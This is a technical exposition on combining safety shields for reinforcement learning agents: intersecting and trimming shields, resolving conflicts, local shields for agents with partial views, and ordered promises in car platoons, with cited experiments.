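If the test succeeds, the intersection of the two shields is already the most permissive joint shield, because W₁ ∩ W₂ = W and the actions both shields permit at s are exactly those with Post(s, a) ⊆ W₁ ∩ W₂. The test examines each state once and looks only one step ahead, since the two winning regions contain all the information about later steps.

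The small tank's shields against running dry and overflowing pass the test, both in the original version and in the version with a delayed pump, where the state also records the pending command.

Narrowing the safe band of the delayed tank to levels 2 and 3 makes the test fail. The shield against falling below 2 cannot start from level 2 with "off" pending, and the shield against rising above 3 cannot start from level 3 with "on" pending. The two remaining states are level 2 with "on" pending and level 3 with "off" pending. From either, the next level may be 2 or 3, depending on the consumer. The first shield must require pumping in case the level is 2, and the second must forbid it in case the level is 3. The shields conflict in both states, so no joint shield exists. Without the delay, the controller would read the new level before deciding, and the same band would cause no conflict.

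If the test fails, the joint winning region is smaller than W₁ ∩ W₂, but the test does not measure how much smaller. The seven-state system loses three of five states, and the delayed tank loses everything. The system can still run without trimming from any starting state where the intersection never leads to a blocked state. In the seven-state system, however, state a leads to e through c.

Pinisetty and colleagues use a similar condition for a single safety property of a reactive program. They represent the property as an automaton and show that an enforcer exists exactly when every non-violating state has a step to another non-violating state. One such step is enough because their enforcer may change the program's inputs as well as its outputs, so it has no opponent. A shield cannot change what the environment does, so the test for shields starts from winning regions rather than the safe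 states.

### Shields that are stricter than necessary

Designers often add a safety margin. Suppose the tank's shield against running dry makes the pump run at level 2 as well as level 1. This shield is correct, because extra pumping cannot make the tank run dry. The shield against overflow also has a margin, so it forbids pumping at level 2 as well as level 3, and it is correct too.

Together the two shields block at level 2. Trimming then deletes level 1, where the first shield requires pumping and the level may rise to 2. It also deletes level 3, where the second shield forbids pumping and the level may fall to 2. Nothing is left, even though the tank has a joint shield that covers all three levels. That joint shield permits both actions at level 2, but the two margins together ruled them out.

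Half of the one-step test still holds for such shields. If two correct shields share an action at every state where both are defined, their intersection is safe and never blocks, by the same argument as before. The intersection may allow fewer actions than the most permissive joint shield and start from fewer states. If strict shields conflict, the designer can't tell from that alone whether the requirements conflict or only the margins do.

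Some strictness is hard to avoid when the state is continuous. Corsi and colleagues divide positions and headings into a grid and treat each cell as a single state. If an input could lead from one cell to several others, the model includes all of those transitions. This keeps the shields safe, but they are most permissive only for the grid model. Two shields can therefore conflict in a cell even though a joint controller for the real system exists there. A finer grid removes some of these false conflicts but takes longer to compute. Corsi and colleagues note that no sound method can find every controller, because controlling nonlinear systems to satisfy temporal rules is undecidable in general.

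### Replacing an action twice

As the three-speed pump showed, shields that replace actions in series can output an action that one of them forbids, even when both permit another. Passing the one-step test does not prevent this. Let A be the shield that permits speeds 0 and 1, and B the one that permits 1 and 2. If B comes first, it accepts the agent's proposal of 2, and A replaces it with 0, which B forbids. Reversing the order does not help, because the final action meets the last shield's requirement but can still violate the other's.

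A simple rule for choosing substitutes prevents this in some cases. If A always chose the permitted speed closest to the proposal, it would replace 2 with 1, which B also permits. The rule works whenever the action is a single number, each shield permits an interval of values, and the two intervals overlap. If A's output lies below B's interval, B raises it only to the lower end of that interval. This value is above A's output and, because the intervals overlap, no higher than A's upper limit, so A permits it too.

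When an action consists of two numbers, the rule can fail even if the permitted sets have no gaps. Suppose the action is a pair (x, y), where A requires y ≤ 0 and B requires y ≥ x. If the agent proposes (2, 1), the closest pair that A permits is (2, 0). The closest pair to (2, 0) that B permits is (1, 1), which violates A's requirement. The pair (0, 0) satisfies both requirements.

Realistic rules can interfere in the same way. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) considers traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not pass from one road to the other unless both lights are red in between. Suppose the farm road has green, no emergency vehicle is coming, and a faulty controller turns both lights green. A shield for the first rule could respond by giving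 green to the highway alone. A separate shield for the third rule would reject that switch, and because its rule does not forbid two green lights, it could turn both green again. Keeping only the farm road green, or turning both lights red, would satisfy all three rules.

Bloem and colleagues prevent this by merging all the rules into one automaton before the shield chooses a correction. For the traffic lights, their tool produced a shield in a fraction of a second. But the number of states in a merged automaton can multiply with each rule, and their bound on the time to build a shield is exponential in that number. The bound is exponential because the shield is also designed to disturb the controller as little as possible, so after an error it tracks every state the controller may have been meant to reach.

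Intersecting before replacing gives the same protection with less computation if the designer has already computed the component shields. In each state, the system finds the actions that both shields permit, after any necessary trimming. It executes the agent's proposed action if it is in this set and otherwise substitutes one that is. The order of the shields no longer matters. For the three-speed pump, the set is {1}, so the agent's 2 becomes 1.

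If a supplier provides only a replacing shield, an engineer can recover its set of permitted actions by proposing each action and recording which ones the shield returns unchanged. This is practical when the list of actions is short and trial proposals don't affect the shield's memory. It also assumes the shield changes only the actions it must.

A shield must reveal the alternatives it permits even when it accepts a proposal. Cano and colleagues define a replacing shield, which keeps a proposed action if it is permitted and otherwise offers the permitted alternatives. Suppose A is a shield of this kind. If the agent proposes speed 2, A offers 0 and 1, and B can select 1. But if the agent proposes 0, A accepts it and passes on only 0. B then rejects 0 and offers 1 and 2, and the system violates A's requirement if it takes 2.

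Research on enforcers that delay events led to a similar remedy. Pinisetty and Tripakis (2016), in *Compositional Runtime Enforcement*, found that neither series nor parallel wiring enforces a combination of properties in general. *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited* later gave a parallel scheme that enforces such combinations for all regular properties. Both enforcers read the same original sequence. Much as with intersection, the system releases a longer sequence only if both would release all of it.

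A machine that cannot wait needs a rule for states where the intersection is empty. A Carnegie Mellon University (2017) presentation on systems with several enforcers lists identifying conflicts and resolving them as separate tasks. Andersson, de Niz and Chaki (2017), in *Combining Symbolic Runtime Enforcers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, resolve conflicts with priorities the designer sets in advance. They write the enforcers as logical formulas, and a solver searches for an action while the system runs. In indoor experiments with small drones, reusing the solver's earlier work made the combination about ten times faster, and the system missed no deadlines.

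Priorities keep the machine running, but the lower-ranked requirement is no longer guaranteed. A system that starts in the joint winning region and follows the trimmed shield needs the priorities only if the environment does something that the model excludes. The series wiring also favours one requirement, but it does so even when some action would satisfy both.

### Requirements that appear while the system runs

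So far the designer has known all the requirements in advance, but a robot exploring an unfamiliar building learns of obstacles only as it approaches them, and each obstacle adds a requirement. With n possible requirements there are 2ⁿ combinations, far too many to compute a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per requirement in advance. While the robot runs, their program intersects the shields for the requirements that currently apply and trims the result. Since each component shield is the most permissive for its requirement, by the theorem above the result is the most permissive shield for that combination, at least in the grid model.

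A new shield can be correct but added too late to prevent a violation. Suppose the seven-state system starts with only requirement 1 and moves from a to c, as shield 1 permits. If requirement 2 is then added, the joint shield covers only a and b, and from c the system has to break one of the requirements.

To rule this out, Corsi and colleagues use a shield that treats everything outside the robot's field of view, a square around it, as an obstacle. They call the square's border a fence. From any position the shield covers, the robot could therefore stay inside the square forever without hitting an obstacle.

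At the next step, the robot sees a slightly different square, and the program computes a shield for it. If the robot's current state is in the new shield's winning region, the new shield takes over. Otherwise, the robot continues with the old one. Corsi and colleagues give an example of why the old shield may be needed. A robot needs the whole visible area for a manoeuvre, and after it moves one cell to the right, an obstacle comes into view that leaves the new shield with no winning state. The robot follows the old shield, which still works, until a handover succeeds.

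They prove that this procedure keeps the robot safe and always leaves it a permitted action, if the obstacles do not move and the first shield covers the starting position. The old shield remains valid because it confines the robot to the old square, where no new obstacle can appear. The method therefore does not extend to arbitrary new requirements. In the seven-state example, falling back on shield 1 would not help, because it gives no protection against f. The method also suits a robot that can stop and reverse, as theirs can. A vehicle that must keep moving would need enough room to circle inside the visible square.

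The experiments used a simulated wheeled robot whose state is its two position coordinates and heading. Its inputs are speed and turning rate, and small disturbances affect all three state variables. A learned controller with access to the entire map steered the robot towards a goal, while the shield had data only for a square extending one unit from the robot in each direction. Corsi and colleagues treated each cell of the square as a possible obstacle with its own shield. The coarsest of their three grids gave 20 × 20 = 400 requirements, and computing a shield for every combination of obstacles would have taken 2⁴⁰⁰ computations.

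The preparation took between about 3 and 19 minutes on a personal computer:

| Cell size (x, y, heading) | Building the grid model | Computing the component shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Corsi and colleagues then compared their method with one that computes a new shield from scratch at every step, running both on 70 randomly generated navigation tasks for each grid. Intersecting and trimming was almost always faster, and its advantage grew as the grid became finer, reaching a factor of five on the finest grid. The average time per step ranged from a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

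The speed-up is substantial, but the slower runs would still be too slow for a moving robot. In the model, the robot makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, and the guarantee holds only if the shield finishes computing within that time. A robot that needs two seconds per decision would have to wait between steps, or its designers would need a model with longer steps. The shields prevented every collision, as their construction ensures, but the robot sometimes got stuck before reaching its goal. The one-step test cannot detect this, because a robot that stands still forever satisfies every safety requirement.

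### Ground and air collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works much like a replacing shield, taking over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying an intact aircraft into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force fielded the system on some F-16 models in 2014. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, it has since saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020.

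A second system manoeuvres the same plane with the same controls to avoid other aircraft. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology* describes both systems as necessary and calls for integrating them. The Air Force Research Laboratory described the integrated system as close to entering service, so only the ground system is an example of protection already in use.

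The seven-state example suggests why integration takes more than installing both systems. The air system waits until the last possible instant to manoeuvre, and the designers of both systems try not to interfere with the pilot's mission. In this respect, both systems resemble most permissive shields, which leave the agent free until only a few safe actions remain. If a jet is diving towards the ground while another aircraft crosses just above it, the ground system may need the jet to climb when the air system needs it to stay low. To avoid such a state, an integrated system would sometimes have to intervene earlier than either system would alone, just as the trimmed shield forbids u₂ at a.

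## Two agents that cannot consult each other: partial views and joint permissions

Two robots without a radio link can't intersect their shields as a single machine can, because no one program reads both permission sets before the robots act. Each shield has to determine its permitted actions from what its own robot sees, and then both robots act at the same moment. A designer can compute each shield over the small part of the state that its robot sees, or compute one shield for the whole system and split it.

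### A game with one unsafe combination

Brorholt and colleagues show the difficulty in a small game. Two agents each pick z or p, and only the joint choice (p, p) is unsafe. The agents could be two robots on either side of a narrow doorway, where p means driving through and z means waiting. The state (x₁, x₂) records their latest choices, with 0 for z and 1 for p, so the unsafe state is (1, 1). Agent 1 sees only x₁, and agent 2 sees only x₂. Brorholt and colleagues list only the moves out of (0, 0), but if the same moves are possible from every state, the game can go on forever, and a central shield permits (z, z), (z, p) and (p, z) in every safe state.

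To build a shield for agent 1 alone, the designer projects the system onto agent 1's view, which makes agent 2's choices part of the environment. In this game, z always leads agent 1 to view 0 and p always leads it to view 1.

The designer must also project the requirement. Ordinary projection counts a view as safe if at least one safe state is consistent with it. Agent 1's view 0 is consistent with (0, 0) and (0, 1), which are both safe. View 1 is consistent with (1, 0), which is safe, and (1, 1), which isn't. Both views therefore count as safe, and agent 1's shield permits both z and p. Agent 2's shield does the same, so both agents may pick p and reach (1, 1). Each shield is correct for its own projected system, which has no unsafe views. The requirement depends only on which values of x₁ and x₂ occur together, and the projection discards that information.

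### The restricted projection

Brorholt and colleagues fix this with a stricter rule, the restricted projection of a safe set φ, which keeps a view only if every full state consistent with that view lies in φ. A designer can also compute the restricted projection by projecting the unsafe states in the ordinary way and removing the resulting views.

| Agent 1's view | Full states behind it | Ordinary projection | Restricted projection |
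|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | safe | safe |
| 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | safe | unsafe |

Agent 1 now has to stay in view 0, so its shield permits only z. Agent 2's shield also permits only z, so the agents can only choose (z, z), which is safe. The two projections give the same result when a requirement depends only on what the agent sees, as with the level limits of a single water tank.

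The paper's lemma shows that the stricter rule is always enough for one agent. Suppose a local shield keeps agent i's view inside the restricted projection of φᵢ, the requirement assigned to that agent. The shield extends to the whole system by permitting every joint action whose i-th part it permits in agent i's current view. The extended shield then guarantees φᵢ, whatever the other agents do.

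For the proof, suppose a run under the extended shield reaches a state s outside φᵢ. Replacing every state in the run with agent i's view of it, and every joint action with agent i's part, gives a run of the projected system in which the local shield permits every action. This run ends in agent i's view of s, which is not in the restricted projection because the unsafe state s maps to it. The local shield has therefore failed in its projected system, which contradicts the assumption.

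The theorem applies when the requirement for the whole system is the intersection of φ₁, …, φₙ and each agent has a local shield of this kind. If the combination of the extended shields exists, it enforces the whole requirement, because every run under the combination is also a run under each extended shield and so, by the lemma, stays inside every φᵢ.

### When the combination exists

The theorem assumes that the extended shields are compatible, since otherwise the system could block.

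When each agent controls its own actions, the combined shields usually don't block the system, because the joint actions they all permit form a rectangular set, which contains every combination of the agents' individually permitted actions. Suppose every agent can carry out each of its actions in every state, whatever the others do, and the system starts in a state where every agent's view lies in its local winning region. Each local shield then permits at least one action, the system can execute any combination of permitted actions, and every agent's next view is again in its local winning region, so the system never blocks.

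The shared pump broke this condition because no available action could fill both tanks. An agent's limited view can break it too. In the projected system, an action is available in a view if it is available in at least one state consistent with that view. Suppose a robot cannot see whether the gate ahead is open. It can drive forward only when the gate is open and turn back only when the gate is shut. A local shield that permits only "forward" can be correct in the projected system, but it permits no action the robot can take when the gate is shut.

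### What the stricter rule costs

In the z/p game, the restricted projection forbids (z, p) and (p, z), although both are safe. Adalat and colleagues use a game of the same form and suppose that the team earns most when agent 1 picks p and agent 2 picks z. The local shields rule out that joint choice, and in the doorway example neither robot ever gets through. Better sensors would not help, because even if both agents saw the whole state, agent 1 still could not see agent 2's choice in the same step and would have to avoid p.

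Other requirements allow no local shield. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives the example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. With two agents and the actions z and p, the safe joint choices are (z, z) and (p, p). Each view is consistent with one safe and one unsafe state, so the restricted projection is empty.

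Adalat and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated warehouse. Their rule concerns an unloaded robot that blocks a robot carrying a requested shelf. In some states the two must make matching moves in the same step, and no move by the blocking robot is safe against everything the carrier might do. The blocking robot can then be left with no permitted actions.

How much a designer loses depends on the requirement assigned to each agent. In the z/p game, both agents received the full requirement, which is the most cautious option. The designer could instead require agent 2 to always pick z and require nothing of agent 1. Each requirement then depends only on what its agent sees, and together they rule out (1, 1). The theorem still applies, and the local shields permit (z, z) and (p, z), including the joint choice that earns the most. Adalat and colleagues treat such a rule for agent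 2 as a promise that agent 1's shield can rely on.

The tanks on the platform, whose total may not exceed 5 units, show a larger difference. Suppose tank 1's shield must keep both tank 1's level and the total within their limits, but observes only tank 1's level. Tank 2 can physically hold up to 4 units, so level 1 is the only level of tank 1 that is safe whatever tank 2 holds. With only one safe level, tank 1 has no shield. The earlier division of the limit into 3 and 2 units avoids this problem.

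Brorholt and colleagues call this kind of arrangement coordination, meaning an agreement about who does what, made before the system runs. They call finding the right local requirements an art and leave it to the designer, both here and in their car platoon example, where each shield relies on another's guarantee.

### Splitting a central shield

Melcer and colleagues automate the agreement by first computing a central shield, which specifies every safe joint action, and then giving each agent a part of it. If no central shield exists, no set of local shields can work either, because their combination would itself be a central shield.

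Their central shield is an automaton with a memory. In each step it reads a label, which is the safety-relevant information that all the agents can observe, such as their relative positions. It uses the label and its memory state to determine which joint actions are safe. After the agents act, it moves to a new memory state, which may depend on the joint action they chose. For the agents to run copies of such a shield without communicating, two properties must hold.

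A shield is Cartesian if it permits every combination of the agents' individually permitted actions, so that the agents can choose independently. Under the even-number rule, a safe Cartesian shield can permit each agent only one action, because an agent that switched between z and p would change the count from even to odd. With n agents, 2ⁿ⁻¹ joint actions are safe, but local shields can permit only one of them at a time.

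A shield is unambiguous if each agent can work out the shield's next memory state from what it observes, without knowing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues adapt an example with water valves to show how this can fail. Each agent controls one valve and observes the flow through every valve, but cannot see whether another agent's valve is open. Water flows irregularly through an open valve, so when an agent observes no flow through another's valve, that valve may be closed, or it may be open but momentarily dry. If the shield's memory records valve settings, for example to stop a valve from switching too often, the agents cannot all keep their copies of that memory up to date.

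A designer can trivially make any central shield satisfy both conditions by choosing one safe joint action for each memory state and label and telling each agent to perform its part. This is safe, but it leaves the agents nothing to learn, so Melcer and colleagues look for larger rectangles.

Splitting a central shield in this way does not create blocked states, provided the agents can always carry out their actions and keep track of the memory state. Every action the central shield permits leads only to states where it permits at least one action, so the designer can keep only one permitted action in each state without any trimming afterwards.

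### The greedy algorithm and right of way

The algorithm handles each memory state and label separately:

1. Pick any safe joint action, and permit each agent its part of it.
2. Take the agents one at a time. For each further action of the current agent, list the new joint actions that would become possible, given what the other agents may already do.
3. Permit the further action if all these joint actions are safe and every agent could still work out the next memory state. Otherwise reject it.

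In the z/p game, suppose the algorithm starts from (z, z) and considers agent 1 first. Permitting p for agent 1 adds only (p, z), which is safe, so the algorithm accepts it. Permitting p for agent 2 would then add (z, p) and (p, p), and the algorithm rejects it because (p, p) is unsafe. Agent 1 may therefore pick either action, and agent 2 must pick z. If the algorithm considers agent 2 first, the roles are reversed. Ambiguity cannot arise because the central shield permits the same three joint actions in every safe state and so needs no memory.

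| Starting joint action | Agent 1 considered first | Agent 2 considered first |
|---|---|---|
| (z, z) | agent 1 free, agent 2 must pick z | agent 1 must pick z, agent 2 free |
| (p, z) | agent 1 free, agent 2 must pick z | agent 1 free, agent 2 must pick z |
| (z, p) | agent 1 must pick z, agent 2 free | agent 1 must pick z, agent 2 free |

Melcer and colleagues say that one agent has right of way. The other must choose actions that are safe whatever the first does, and the first must leave the other at least one safe action. Starting from (p, z) gives agent 1 right of way in either order, because agent 2 must accommodate p from the beginning.

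Neither result is larger than the other, and no safe rectangle contains both, since the smallest rectangle that does also contains (p, p). A single agent has a most permissive shield because the union of correct shields is also correct. That argument fails for agents that choose separately. There may be several different maximal choices of local shields, meaning choices to which no further action can be added safely. All of them are safe, so safety alone is not a reason to prefer one. For example, if the team earns most from (p, z), giving agent 2 right of way is equally safe but rules out that joint action.

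Right of way can change from state to state. If both agents see the latest joint choice, the designer can give right of way to agent 1 in state (0, 0) and to agent 2 in state (1, 0). For example, the second robot may go through the doorway once the first has driven through. Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order in which the algorithm considers the agents, which spreads right of way among them without the designer having to assign it state by state.

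The resulting local shields provably enforce the original central shield, assuming that every action is available in every state. The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. All the copies start in the same memory state. As long as they are in the same state and read the same label, the central shield also permits any combination of actions that they permit. The next label then determines a single new memory state, so the copies remain in the same state as each other. Each agent's permitted set is never empty, because it contains that agent's part of the joint action from which the algorithm started.

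If the central shield is already Cartesian and unambiguous, the algorithm produces a maximally permissive set of local shields. Otherwise, the local shields permit at least as much as the trivial solution. Splitting the central shield takes time linear in the number of pairs of memory states and labels, but the central shield must be computed first. For a large group of agents, that may require too much computation, in which case only the projection method is left.

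### How much freedom the local shields kept

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues tested the algorithm with two agents that had to swap places on a grid without colliding. Each agent could move in four directions or stay still, which gives 25 joint actions. Computing the central shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. On average, the central shield permitted 23.30 joint actions and the local shields together permitted 22.07, whereas the trivial solution would have permitted one.

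These averages cover all the shield's states, and in most of them the agents are probably not competing for the same square. When the agents are close together, the local shields are stricter and let at most one agent move into a contested area. So the small average loss may be concentrated in the states where coordination is most useful.

The agents then learned by trial and error on four maps, with fixed and random starting positions. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. Without a shield, the trained agents still violated the rule in six of the eight settings, at worst about 12 times in 100 test episodes. Rewards were mostly similar under central and local shields. However, on one map with random starts, agents earned 73.1 with local shields and 78.1 with the central shield, and on another they earned 80.3 with local shields and 88.4 with the central one. On other maps, agents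 earned slightly more with local shields.

A second test used two particles with momentum, which had to avoid colliding or drifting more than 10 units apart. In one version, the agents could see positions but not speeds. From random starts, agents without a shield committed about 116 violations per 100 episodes, while shielded agents committed none because the shield remembered successive positions and could infer the speeds from them. Agents with local shields also received higher rewards than those with the central shield, 80.5 against 70.8. Allowing fewer joint actions therefore does not necessarily reduce the rewards agents learn to obtain.

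All this depends on an accurate model. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious bugs before they had correct ones. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025) try to do without a model by training the local shields themselves. A neural network for each agent i gives every action aᵢ in state s a safety score Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) between 0 and 1, and the shield permits actions that score above 0.5. The program predicts the safety of a joint action a as

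F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ)),

where D is another learned function. If training correctly teaches F that (p, p) is unsafe, the formula forces at least one agent's score for p to be low, so at least one local shield forbids p. The function D is necessary because the safe joint actions need not form a rectangle. It lets the program record that (z, p) is safe even when agent 2's shield forbids p. The program also rescales the scores so that each agent's best action always scores 1, and no permission set can be empty.

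In a grid world and two kitchen layouts from a cooking game, the number of unsafe actions fell to zero during training. But the agents had to take unsafe actions to learn which ones to avoid, and the guarantee holds only where the networks have learned the correct answer. The method also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that every state has a safe joint action, since rescaling a score cannot create one.

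### Agents that see different things

The 2022 algorithm requires all agents to read the same label, but in the original z/p game each agent sees only its own latest choice. Giving right of way to agent 1 in (0, 0) and to agent 2 in (1, 0) therefore no longer lets both robots through. Agent 2 sees 0 in both states and may pick p only if its shield permits p in both, so it has to keep waiting.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) extend the method to such cases in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. Their simpler algorithm chooses a maximal safe rectangle in every state. For each observation, it then permits an agent only the actions that the chosen rectangles allow in every state that could produce that observation. The algorithm fails if this leaves any agent with no action for an observation.

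They show with two states that an unlucky choice can cause this. In state s₀ both agents must pick the same action, and in s₁ they must pick different ones. Agent 1 can tell the states apart, but agent 2 cannot. Suppose the algorithm has agent 1 always pick a₀. Agent 2 would then need to pick a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, so it has no action that is safe in both. If agent 2 always picks a₀ instead, agent 1 can stay safe by picking a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁. The agent with the better view should adapt, but an algorithm that handles each state separately cannot ensure this.

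Trying every combination of rectangles is impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues therefore translate the problem into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values making such a formula true. The formula expresses three conditions:

- In every state, the solver chooses one maximal safe rectangle.
- If that rectangle excludes an action for an agent, the agent's shield forbids the action for every observation that the agent might make in that state.
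- For every observation, each agent has at least one permitted action.

Considering only maximal rectangles is enough, because enlarging a smaller rectangle in a solution can only add permitted actions, so no agent's set becomes empty.

A failed search still does not prove that safe local shields are impossible. The search covers only shields that react to the current observation, and an agent that remembers earlier observations may tell more states apart. The general problem of synthesizing controllers for agents with different observations is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Melcer and colleagues partly address this by letting each shield use a fixed number of past observations. For the particles with unobserved speeds, neither algorithm found memoryless local shields, but adding one past observation was enough, because two successive positions reveal a speed.

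Their hardest test placed two agents in the dark. Each had to move in every step and could see only adjacent squares, unless it switched on a flashlight, which then needed several steps to recharge. The 2022 algorithm did not apply, the simpler 2024 algorithm failed, and the SAT-based one succeeded. On a 6 × 6 grid with a recharge time of six steps and random starts, memory made a large difference:

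| Shield | Average return | Time to split the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Local, current observation only | −23.8 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Local, one past observation | 30.0 | 3 seconds |
| Local, two past observations | 62.9 | 273 seconds |
| Central | 76.9 | no split needed |

With two past observations, the formula had almost 26 million variables. Unshielded agents earned a higher return than any of these, 83.5, but still committed between five and six violations per 100 episodes. The returns varied considerably between training runs, especially for the first two local shields, so the exact differences are uncertain. Their direction is plausible, though, because an agent that remembers where it last saw the other can identify moves that remain safe for a short time after the light goes out.

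Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each local shield a longer memory. The shield tracks all the states that the central shield could be in, given what its agent has observed so far. In one example, two agents on a small grid see nothing, so a shield that uses only the current observation cannot help them. The designer writes down a sequence of safe states that brings both agents to their targets, and each local shield follows it by counting steps. Neither agent ever collides or runs out of permitted actions.

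Yang and Yoshida also tested agents that moved at random on grids with obstacles. Three unshielded agents on a 4 × 4 grid collided in 97% of runs. Both shields they compared prevented every collision. When each agent could see one cell in every direction, a cautious shield always left every agent a permitted action, but it often kept the agents where they were, and all three reached their targets in fewer than 1% of runs. A more permissive shield raised this success rate to 26%, but in 41% of runs it eventually left some agent with no safe action. Extending the agents' view to two cells reduced these failures to 2%.

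The cautious shield's blocking was avoidable, since non-blocking local shields existed in the same setting. Yang and Yoshida's program picks the largest safe rectangle for each situation separately, then intersects each agent's action sets across the situations that agent cannot tell apart. As with s₀ and s₁, this can leave an agent with no action that is safe in all of them.

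## Cars in a platoon and doors held open: shields that rely on each other's promises

A local shield that has to work whatever the other agents do often guards against actions that those agents' shields already forbid. A designer can avoid this by letting the shield rely on a local promise, which is a requirement that another agent's shield enforces. The combination is safe if the agents can be ordered so that each shield relies only on promises from earlier agents. If two shields rely on each other's promises, the system can reach an unsafe state even though each shield is correct under its own assumption.

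### A car with another car behind it

Brorholt and colleagues model a platoon of n cars, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car, and an agent drives each of the others. Once a second, each agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared. Speeds range from −10 (reversing) to 20 metres per second. The gap dᵢ between car i and the car ahead must stay strictly between 0 and 200 metres. If a gap closes to 0, both cars are damaged and stop, and their agents can no longer control them.

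Agent i observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap dᵢ between them. The natural requirement for its shield is 0 < dᵢ < 200, which depends only on what the agent observes.

Car 1, at the back, has a shield for this requirement. The gap it needs depends on both cars' speeds. Suppose car 1 is travelling at 20 metres per second and car 2 at 10, and both brake as hard as they can. The gap shrinks by 10 metres a second for 10 seconds, until car 2 is reversing at full speed, and then by another 25 metres before car 1 matches car 2's speed. At those starting speeds, car 1 therefore needs a gap of more than 125 metres.

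Car 2 has no such shield. Its local model does not include the gap behind it, so whatever car 2 observes, car 1 may be about to run into it. After a collision car 2 stands still, and car 3 can drive more than 200 metres away or reverse into it. Letting car 2 observe the gap behind it would not help, because it cannot make car 1 brake and can escape only towards car 3. The same is true of every other car with a follower.

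But car 1's shield already prevents the collision. If the designer assumes this when modelling car 2, the model no longer includes the rear-end collision, and car 2's problem is the same as car 1's. The designer can then build a shield for car 2, assume its guarantee when modelling car 3, and so on up the platoon. Brorholt and colleagues remark that human drivers reason in the same way.

### The ordered rule

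The general rule starts from a requirement split into parts φ₁, …, φₙ, one per agent, with the agents in a fixed order. Shield i may rely on φⱼ only if j comes before i. The designer computes it in three steps:

1. Take the whole system and remove every joint action that the most permissive shield for φ₁ ∩ … ∩ φᵢ₋₁ forbids.
2. Project what is left onto agent i's view.
3. Compute a local shield that keeps this view inside the restricted projection of φᵢ, which counts a view as safe only if every state behind it is safe.

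Brorholt and colleagues prove that the combination of these shields, if it exists, keeps the whole requirement.

The proof is by induction on the order of the shields. Shield 1 assumes nothing about the other agents, so it enforces φ₁ whatever they do. Now suppose the first i − 1 shields together enforce φ₁ to φᵢ₋₁. The most permissive shield for those requirements permits everything that any correct shield permits, so the system used to compute shield i contains every step still possible under the first i − 1 shields. Shield i enforces φᵢ in that larger system, and removing steps cannot create a violation, so the first i shields together enforce φ₁ to φᵢ.

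Computing the shield in step 1 exactly could take as much computation as a central shield. The proof shows that this isn't necessary, because the designer can use any local model that contains every step that can happen while the earlier promises hold. For car 2, the designer can delete the collision with car 1 from the original local model.

The order has to start at the back of the platoon. If it started at the front, the shield for car n − 1 would have no promise to rely on, and car n − 2 could run into that car. The drawback of starting at the back is that shield 2 cannot rely on car 3's promise, so it must allow for car 3 hitting car 4 and stopping instantly. If cars 2 and 3 are both travelling at 20 metres per second, car 2 would then need more than 100 metres to stop, even though car 3's shield always prevents that collision.

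Local shields took far less time to compute than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents. They stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3% complete. When they cut the limit on the gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. A local shield for the full 200-metre range took 6.5 seconds. Every agent has the same kind of view and the same requirement, so one computation was enough for a platoon of ten cars.

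The shielded agents had no accidents in the evaluation. Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents without a shield, using a standard multi-agent learning method and a penalty for every unsafe step. The goal was to keep the gaps between cars small, and the best unshielded policy kept them smaller than the shielded agents did, but it drove so close to the car in front that it risked a crash.

A second case shows that the promises may have to go beyond the original requirement. Ten chemical production units pass material to one another, and units 9 and 10 supply two consumers. No unit may exceed its storage capacity, and units 9 and 10 must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot guarantee this alone, because its one external provider cannot cover everything the consumer may draw. It needs the units upstream to have material, but the original requirement allows those units to run empty, so Brorholt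 and colleagues added the promise that no unit ever runs empty. Units 1 to 3 rely on no other unit, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to the consumers. Computing all the local shields took less than a second.

### Promises in a circle

On a ring road, every car in the platoon has another behind it. Every shield then relies on the promise of the car behind, so no car can come first in the order. Yet the shields from the straight road still work if the cars start undamaged and at suitable distances. As long as no car is damaged, each shield keeps its own gap within the limits for the next step, whatever the car ahead does. No collision happens in that step, so the same argument applies to the step after it.

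The order is needed because shields that all rely on each other's promises can permit an unsafe outcome. In the z/p game, two agents each choose z or p, and only (p, p) is unsafe. Suppose both agents see the whole state and are both given the full requirement. The designer computes shield 1 by assuming that agent 2 keeps the requirement, which removes (p, p) from the system. In the system that remains, p is harmless, so shield 1 permits both actions. Shield 2 permits both for the same reason, so neither shield excludes (p, p).

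The ordered rule avoids this. Agent 1 comes first, so it cannot rely on a promise from agent 2 and must choose z. Agent 2 can rely on agent 1's promise and may choose either action. Being later in the order therefore gives an agent more freedom.

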